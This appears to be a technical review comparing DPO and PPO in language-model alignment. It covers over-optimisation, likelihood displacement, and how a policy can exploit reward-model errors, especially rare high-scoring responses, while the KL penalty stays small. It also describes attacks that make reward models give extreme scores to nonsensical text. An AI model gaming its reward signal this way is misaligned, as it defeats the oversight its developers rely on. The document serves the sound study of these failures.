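Each comparison removes at most one dimension of this freedom. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 92,000 comparisons, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ 100-token responses.

Conflicting preferences matter because they make the DPO loss lowest at a finite gap between the two responses. If one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no policy that gives every response positive probability can reach the minimum. The paper treats conflict as a way to meet the harder condition of its proposition, that some vector in the null space involves the compared responses. But lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount always meets that condition, with or without conflict.

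### Does DPO have solutions that PPO lacks?

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and then optimising the KL-penalised objective with PPO also minimises the DPO loss. Some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained that way, which seems to make DPO the riskier method.

The derivation of DPO partly explains this. If a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the policy that is optimal for it under the KL penalty also minimises the DPO loss. DPO can therefore arrive at any exploit that PPO could find by optimising such a reward model exactly.

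PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's only if DPO has a solution that PPO can't produce. The theorem's proof uses the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) as an example. The formula for PPO's optimum multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, so PPO can't give any probability to the third response, whose reference probability is zero. The example depends on that probability being exactly zero, which never happens with a real language model.

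Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and take a policy that gives the first response 0.1, the third 0.9 and the second almost nothing. Let the reward of each response be $\beta u(y)$. At $\beta = 1$, the first response gets −1.59 and the third gets 3.81. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives back the same policy, so it is the exact KL-regularised optimum for this reward. A reward model trained on the one comparison can assign these scores, because the data do not constrain the third response's score. The same construction turns any DPO solution into a PPO solution, provided that the reference model gives every response positive probability and the reward model can represent any set of scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same correspondence: a best-fitting reward determines a DPO policy, which is also the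 RLHF policy when $\beta$ is the same.

Real networks can't represent every function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses how this limitation affects RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited comparisons between responses sampled from the reference model. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

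RLHF can also need fewer comparisons. In one construction, where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, DPO's error after $n$ comparisons is at least of order $d/n$. RLHF can reduce the error to about $k \log d / n$ by fitting a reward model that uses only a few features. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92. These differences concern what the methods can represent or estimate. The analysis doesn't address the responses that real datasets miss, because unlimited samples from a reference model with full support would eventually cover every response.

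In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that the two methods pursue different objectives whenever RLHF's own optimum makes the worse of two responses more likely. That can happen when the reference model strongly favours the worse response. For example, if the reference model makes the better response 100 times less likely than the worse one, the reward difference is 1 and beta is 0.5, the optimum raises the better response's relative probability by a factor of $e^2$, which still leaves it 13.5 times less likely. Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy keeps favouring the worse response. But the derivation of DPO doesn't require the optimum to rank pairs correctly, and when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at this same ratio, so both methods seem to share the weakness.

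### Where the penalty applies

If both methods have the same solutions in theory, the practical difference must come from which solution training finds. PPO computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, so if the policy moves toward response C, the log ratio of C lowers the reward that PPO maximises. DPO never computes the log ratio of C.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, make this precise. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the compared responses. Suppose some uncompared response has a reward $r_{\max}$ at least as high as that of every compared one. The solution to this problem then gives each compared response the probability

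$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The exponent is at most −1, so every compared response drops to 37% of its reference probability or less. With the scores from the summarisation example (1 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C) and beta = 1, the probabilities are 0.009 for A, 0.003 for B and 0.988 for C. Under the ordinary penalty, C's probability is only 0.375. A is 2.72 times as likely as B in both cases, so the DPO loss is identical. The loss therefore does nothing to prevent DPO training from ending at the more extreme policy, though this doesn't predict that it will.

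The two kinds of reward also extrapolate differently. A reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of individual tokens. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward consistently generalised worse than a reward model in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

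Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found mixed results when they compared explicit reward models with the implicit reward in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward models ranked paraphrased or translated responses more accurately than the implicit reward did, and usually ordinary held-out responses too. The implicit reward did about as well or better when models trained on general chat were tested on maths and code. They argue that the implicit reward did worse on paraphrases because it depends heavily on the exact tokens, so training that raises it for one response can leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a reworded version.

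One experiment shows that a policy can satisfy comparisons by changing very little. Researchers trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to prefer correct answers to a graph puzzle, which asks for a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the policy generated no correct routes.

### Xu's comparisons of DPO and PPO

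Xu and colleagues also built a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight responses, small networks for the policy and reward model, and comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. The reference probability was well above zero, so the result doesn't rely on the loophole in the theorem. It supports the explanation based on where the penalty applies, though it is only one small example.

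The larger test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In each pair, they preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the one labelled safer. Models not used in training judged the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a model released by the dataset's creators.

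| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor first result to the mismatch between Alpaca and the preference data. The improvement after extra fine-tuning fits this explanation, but fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Dropping pairs of safe responses raised safety further but also removed the pairs that taught helpfulness.

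On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, DPO lowered a fine-tuned model's pass rate from 15.2% to 0%, and the resulting policy wrote meaningless code. PPO reached 22.4%. PPO's reward came from running the programs, while DPO learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The result is strong evidence that DPO can ruin a policy even with accurate labels, but it doesn't compare DPO with PPO on a learned reward model. PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another coding benchmark, PPO with a basic setup lowered the pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. After several changes, including much larger batches, it reached 44.4%.

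### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found with reward models. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of forum-post summaries, at seven values of beta. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts beat the summaries in the dataset.

They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three losses depend only on the margin $m = \beta[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]$, so all three leave uncompared responses equally free. They differ in how they treat a large margin:

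| Method | Loss | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(m - 1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1 - m)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With each method, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies mostly reached their best win rate after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse. This decline began before the policies had trained on any comparison twice, so repeating the data can't have caused it.

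IPO did best. At a given beta its policies stayed closer to the reference model, and its largest policy showed little or no decline. A likely reason is that IPO pulls the margin back once it exceeds 1. SLiC only removes the incentive for a larger margin and performed about as well as DPO, so removing the incentive doesn't seem to be enough.

The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and declined almost at once. Gao and colleagues had found that over-optimisation depended on the size of the reward model but hardly on the size of the policy. These results are compatible because in DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

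The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fits about as well, so the two settings are similar only in the general shape of the curve. Within each model size, neither training loss nor implicit reward accuracy had a discernible relationship with win rate. Win rates still declined after correcting for length.

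To see where the probability goes, the team built a task small enough to track every possible response. A policy makes three consecutive choices from three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single comparison. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the comparison, while the compared sequences often lost probability. Repeated DPO runs ended with different distributions, as expected if many solutions have the same loss. The team deliberately used a single comparison, which is an extreme case.

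Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a link with extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning. In this view, each next-token logit multiplied by beta is an estimate $Q$ of the reward still to come, and the value of a partial response is

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{\text{tokens}} e^{Q/\beta}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never follow this partial response in the data. The network has to extrapolate their values. When beta is small, $V$ is close to the largest $Q$, so a single overestimate can largely determine it. The team offers this as an interpretation and didn't test it separately.

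Gemma 2 2B showed the same rise and fall when trained on dialogue data from Anthropic using DPO and SLiC. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this pattern as common to direct alignment methods, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes reweighting the comparisons as a remedy. Both papers rely on the 2024 results for the general pattern, so the evidence for the full rise and fall across losses, betas and model sizes comes mainly from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

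### When the preferred response becomes less likely

During DPO training, even the preferred responses often lose probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, defined as a drop in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls.

In a real network all responses share parameters, so an update meant for one pair also changes responses that nobody compared. This would not happen if every response had its own independent logit. An update of size $g$ would raise the winner's logit by $g$, lower the loser's by $g$ and leave the other logits unchanged. The winner's log probability would change by $g(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l))$, which is never negative. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly concludes that DPO has no preference signal for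 a response missing from the data, and makes no update there.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and dispreferred responses gradually declined during training. The paper interprets this as a sign that probability moves out of distribution, and attributes the shift to both the loss itself and the fixed data. The measurement alone can't establish this, because it covers only two exact strings, so probability that moved to a close paraphrase of the preferred response would also count as leaving the data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on test data.

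Some decline in the average log ratio of the preferred responses is unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses, which makes them resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the average is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log ratio over the reference model's answers is $0.5 \ln 1.8 + 0.5 \ln 0.2 = -0.51$, although the policy still gives only good answers. In the Pythia runs, win rates improved at first as this average fell, and only later got worse.

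Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested this by training models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

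This happens because of how a language model computes logits. The model represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each token $z$ as a vector $W_z$. The token's logit is $W_z \cdot h$. The update to $h$ points in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. If the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

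For example, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first coordinate stands for disagreement. The update direction is (−1, 2). A step of 0.5 changes the logit of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2.5 and "Yes" by +2. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. The update widens the logit gap between "No" and "Never", as intended, but also makes "Yes" six times as likely. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

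For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred and dispreferred response. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 comparisons, with different scores in each group. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits between the two responses barely predicted this loss.

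"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports an experiment in which Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model preferred refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so training lowered one refusal relative to a very similar one. Compliant answers became more likely, even though none had been compared for those requests. The model wrote the responses itself, so collecting comparisons from the initial policy doesn't prevent the problem. Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similarly the model represents the two responses, prevented the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the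 preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

Nobody can yet predict in general which responses will gain probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability may shift to other responses that were already likely before DPO. In experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), probability became concentrated on the sequence formed by the model's most likely tokens, while the preferred responses and unseen alternatives became less likely. This is harmless if the model's most likely response is good, but DPO cannot check whether it is. The risk is greater in maths and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened performance on such tasks.

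Recent work tries to prevent displacement. Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with one that does not favour lowering the probabilities of the compared responses. When training Llama 3 8B Instruct on forum-post summaries, they report less displacement and less over-optimisation than with DPO, and competitive benchmark results. In the experiments of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a supervised term largely suppressed the decline in the probabilities of preferred responses, though the paper included no run without the term for comparison. The same paper cites a 2026 study of 20 DPO variants in which none outperformed plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

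## Why can a policy stay close to the reference model on average and still exploit the reward?

The KL divergence can be small even when the probability of a particular response has changed a lot. The divergence averages the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over the policy's own responses, so a response that makes up 1% of the policy's output contributes only 1% of its log ratio. The logarithm also shrinks large ratios, so making a response 10,000 times more likely adds only 9.2 to its log ratio.

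### What a rare response costs

Suppose the reference model gives a flawed response a probability of one in a million. The policy raises this to 1% and scales down all other responses equally. The KL divergence is then

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} = 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

A policy that shifts two equally likely responses to 70% and 30% has the same divergence. These cases differ in the largest ratio of policy to reference probability. They also differ in the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio over the policy's responses, minus 1.

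| Change | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely responses to 70% and 30% | 0.082 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| One in a million to 0.1% | 0.006 | 1,000 | 1 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 10,000 | 100 |
| One in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| One in a million to 50% | 6.21 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The flawed response can also stand for a whole class, such as all answers that end with a certain phrase. If the policy multiplies the probability of every answer in the class by the same factor, the figures stay the same.

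*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergences, a family that includes all three measures. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. For the policy that produces the flawed response 1% of the time, the three divergences are 0.08, 4.6 and 9.2.

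*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) connects the chi-squared divergence to reward error through a bound that multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses by $\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$. Suppose the reward model overrates the flawed response by 5 points and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is $5 \times \sqrt{0.000001} = 0.005$. On the policy's responses, the average overestimate is $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$, ten times as large. The multiplier for this policy is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10. For the policy that shifts two responses to 70% and 30%, it is only 1.08.

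*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the average ratio, $1 + \chi^2$, to measure how well data from the reference model cover a policy. It argues that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model, and bases a variant of DPO on the chi-squared divergence.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how often a policy produces a particular rare response, as best-of-n sampling shows. With $n = 100$, the KL divergence is about 3.6 nats, 44 times that of the policy above. But best-of-n can return a one-in-a-million response only if it is among the 100 samples, which happens 0.01% of the time. The policy above produces the flawed response 100 times as often, despite its much smaller divergence. In general, best-of-n can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality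 of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that penalises probability ratios above a chosen limit, on the grounds that responses the reference model rarely produces are more prone to reward hacking.

### How much reward it takes

At the optimum, a reward advantage multiplies a response's relative probability by the exponential of the advantage over beta, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, uses to explain reward hacking. If all other responses have the same score, a one-in-a-million response therefore reaches a probability of one half when its reward advantage is

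$$\beta \ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8\,\beta$$

Suppose the reference model gives an exploiting response a probability of one in a million. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, a reward advantage of 9.2 beta over the other responses raises that probability to 1%, 13.8 beta raises it to 50%, and 18.4 beta raises it to 99%. Beta can be small in practice. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 0.005 in its main PPO experiments, so 13.8 beta is 0.069 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer the higher-scoring of two responses 51.7% of the time when their rewards differ by that much. Training usually stops well before the optimum, but with beta this small, the penalty offers almost no protection against exploitation at the optimum.

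*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the outcome gets further from the ideal as the reward error grows and as beta shrinks.

### The theorem on heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked how much proxy reward a policy can gain at a negligible KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Write the proxy reward as true utility plus error, $r = g + \varepsilon$. The answer depends on the upper tail of the proxy reward over the reference model's responses, that is, on how quickly very high values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

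$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

which means that the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a draw lands ten standard deviations above its mean about once in $10^{23}$ times. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, this happens about once in 5,000.

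The theorem states that if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then no matter how high a reward target and how small a KL limit we choose, some policy has a mean proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

To build such a policy, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the mean, however high the threshold. The KL divergence is at most about

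$$\frac{c}{t}\, \ln \frac{1}{P(r > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as $t$, and the cost never vanishes. Setting $c = 10$ gives:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above it | KL divergence if $P(r > t) = t^{-3}$ | KL divergence if $P(r > t) = e^{-t}$ |
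|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In every row, the mean reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the exponential tail. If $c$ also grows slowly with the threshold, the heavy-tailed gain grows without bound while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

A language model can implement this policy if it can represent any distribution over next tokens. The policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on the response's score, and the resulting probabilities determine the next-token probabilities.

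If true utility is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change its mean only slightly, and the change vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. When the proxy reward is this utility plus a heavy-tailed error, the policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward and be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though average quality doesn't have to fall. The policy almost always answers as the reference model would, but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high proxy reward.

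The weakness isn't specific to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also considered accepting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, where the proxy reward is the sum of utility and an independent error. If the error's tail is much heavier than the utility's, the mean utility of accepted responses returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. A very high proxy reward nearly always comes from an extreme error, so it carries almost no information about utility.

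One simulation used best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, and in most cases utility had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normally distributed errors, the utility of the selected sample kept rising. In five of the six cases with lognormal or Student's t errors, it began to decline somewhere between 100 and 1,000 samples. An error with infinite variance prevented any real improvement.

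### When the error is light-tailed and independent

If error and utility are independent over the reference model's responses, the multiplier in the formula for the optimum splits in two:

$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{g/\beta} \times e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$$

The second factor does not affect the distribution of utility, so mean utility rises as beta falls, as it would with a perfect reward model. The earlier covariance rule gives the same answer, since the covariance of $g$ and $r$ is then the variance of $g$, which is never negative. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when both parts are light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise utility without limit.

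This conclusion holds only if the error's tails are thinner than any exponential, as in a normal distribution. The definition above also counts an exponential tail as light, but if the error's tail is $e^{-t}$, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is infinite when beta is 1 or less, and there is no optimum.

Whether error is independent of utility matters more in practice, because independent, light-tailed error can't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse, so error and utility are related. Under the covariance rule, utility falls when the covariance between error and utility is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of utility.

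Selecting for high reward can also fail when the error averages zero at every level of utility. Suppose utility has a standard normal distribution. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and all others get none. Almost all very high scores then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, even though the reward model scores every excellent response correctly. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, say that the mean utility of accepted responses goes to 0 as the acceptance threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because a mediocre response needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold if its utility is near 1. In both cases, mean utility stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the normal error were independent of utility.

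### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two reward models that did reasonably well on a standard benchmark: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's responses were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense.

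Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the team also used a method developed for adversarial attacks to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points of mean reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy gains a lot of reward with almost no KL divergence.

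These results are evidence against heavy tails in two reward models, but they don't show that the KL penalty works. The measured scores combine utility and error, and the error could depend on utility even if the error is light-tailed. A sample of 16,000 responses also has a 98.4% chance of missing a one-in-a-million response. Even with a light tail, such a response can still get most of the optimal policy's probability when beta is small. Kwa and colleagues therefore argue that the success of RLHF with imperfect rewards needs an explanation beyond the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far the policy can move but leaves the wrong reward in place.

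Zhang and colleagues agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They found heavier tails when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The attack can produce nonsensical text that the reward model still scores highly. With a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

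The experiment differed from ordinary training because the reward model did not see the prompt and received the policy's token IDs directly, even though the two models use different vocabularies. The heavy-tailed scores also came from the attacking policy's responses, whereas the theorem concerns scores for the reference model's responses. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can give extreme scores that ordinary sampling would not find.

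### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem proves that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family among many that achieve a high reward. With a fixed penalty weight, they think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could also let utility grow.

They are more pessimistic about setups that hold the KL divergence at a target value. A policy can gain reward without raising the divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme, but it then has to exploit less often or give up quality on ordinary responses. Once the mean reward is very high, giving up quality loses far less reward than exploiting less often, so they expect utility to end up close to the reference model's. They argue this informally and don't prove it.

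A policy must also sample an exploit before the reward can reinforce it. Fu and colleagues trained for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. With one response per prompt, a fixed policy would have a 3% chance of producing a particular one-in-a-million response. Training is more likely to find an exploit through a series of small changes that each earn slightly more reward.

Kwa and colleagues deliberately added an exploitable error to the reward in a PPO experiment with Pythia 1B. Their proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual, then later filled its text with the word as the proxy reward passed one billion. They do not report the divergence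 the policy reached, so the run doesn't establish that the policy stayed close to the reference model while exploiting the reward. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented the exploit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the proxy reward's tail separately from that of its ranking of responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and raised the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. This made the tail much heavier but left the order of the responses unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward, which came from a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

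All the penalties had a weight of 1. For any policy, a higher-order Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

The theorem requires rewards with no practical upper limit. Every real reward is already bounded, because a model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, but a bound helps only if it is small enough relative to beta. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model scores 1 while everything else scores 0. The optimal policy gives that response a probability of 2% when beta is 0.1 and 99.8% when beta is 0.05.

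Fu and colleagues propose a bounded reward called preference as reward (PAR). It takes the score of the policy's response, subtracts the score of a response sampled from the reference model, and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. Averaged over several reference responses, this is the reward model's estimate of how often judges would prefer the policy's response. The reward rises fastest when the two scores are close and levels off when the policy's score is much higher.

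In the summarisation example, where A, B and C score 1, 0 and 4, averaging over the reference model's responses turns these scores into 0.60, 0.38 and 0.96. A beta of 0.227 makes the comparison fair, because A is then 2.72 times as likely as B, as it is with the raw scores at beta = 1. The probability of C, the overrated response, falls from 37.5% to 12%, and mean true reward rises from 0.08 to 0.52, slightly above the reference model's 0.47. But C still has the highest reward, so the policy will almost always produce it if beta is small enough.

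Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's responses against those of the supervised model that the policy started from. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, bounded above but not below | 47.6% |
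| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the policy's average score, so there is always more reward to gain. Rescaling also uses a moving minimum and maximum, but it keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a given gain in raw score adds less reward as the range widens. In separate runs with a fixed ceiling, lowering the ceiling improved the win rate, as did raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1.

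The bound alone can't explain PAR's success. Raising a response's score from 3 to 10 points above the reference increases its sigmoid reward by only 0.047, but with the beta of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the response still becomes about 13,000 times as likely at the optimum. The benefit must therefore come largely from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum. They attribute much of it to PPO's value function, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. In line with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value function. Qwen3-4B showed no clear collapse even with raw rewards. PAR mainly kept quality high for longer, which leaves more time to stop training, and did little to improve a run's best checkpoint.

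Even when scores are bounded, their distribution matters. Hsu and colleagues analyse how to choose among sampled responses scored between 0 and 1. They recommend simply picking high-scoring responses when few score near the maximum, and selecting more cautiously when many do.

Bounding the reward can also discard real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward is bounded, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large gain or loss from an enormous one. Bounding discards less when the reward model is trained on comparisons, because scores far above those of any compared response are mostly extrapolation.

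## Can the reference model be trusted on unfamiliar inputs?

The KL penalty discourages a response only as much as the reference model makes it unlikely. Developers rely on the reference model because it imitates people who would not behave in certain ways. But in situations missing from its training data, the model can give noticeable probability to behaviour that those people would never choose. A policy can then adopt that behaviour with little KL penalty. This can happen even when rewards are bounded, without the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

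### A good imitation limits the wrong divergence

Training a reference model to predict a trusted source minimises KL(source ‖ reference). This divergence is large when the model gives low probability to something the source does, but it barely changes when the model gives a little probability to something the source never does. Safety depends on a different quantity, KL(policy ‖ source). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this quantity can be infinite even when the policy is close to a reference model that imitates the source well.

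Suppose the source never takes a certain action and the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. KL(source ‖ reference) is only 0.01 nats, so the reference model imitates the source very well. A policy identical to the reference model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the source. A policy that takes that action every time is only 4.6 nats from the reference model.

### Why a careful predictor keeps strange behaviour possible

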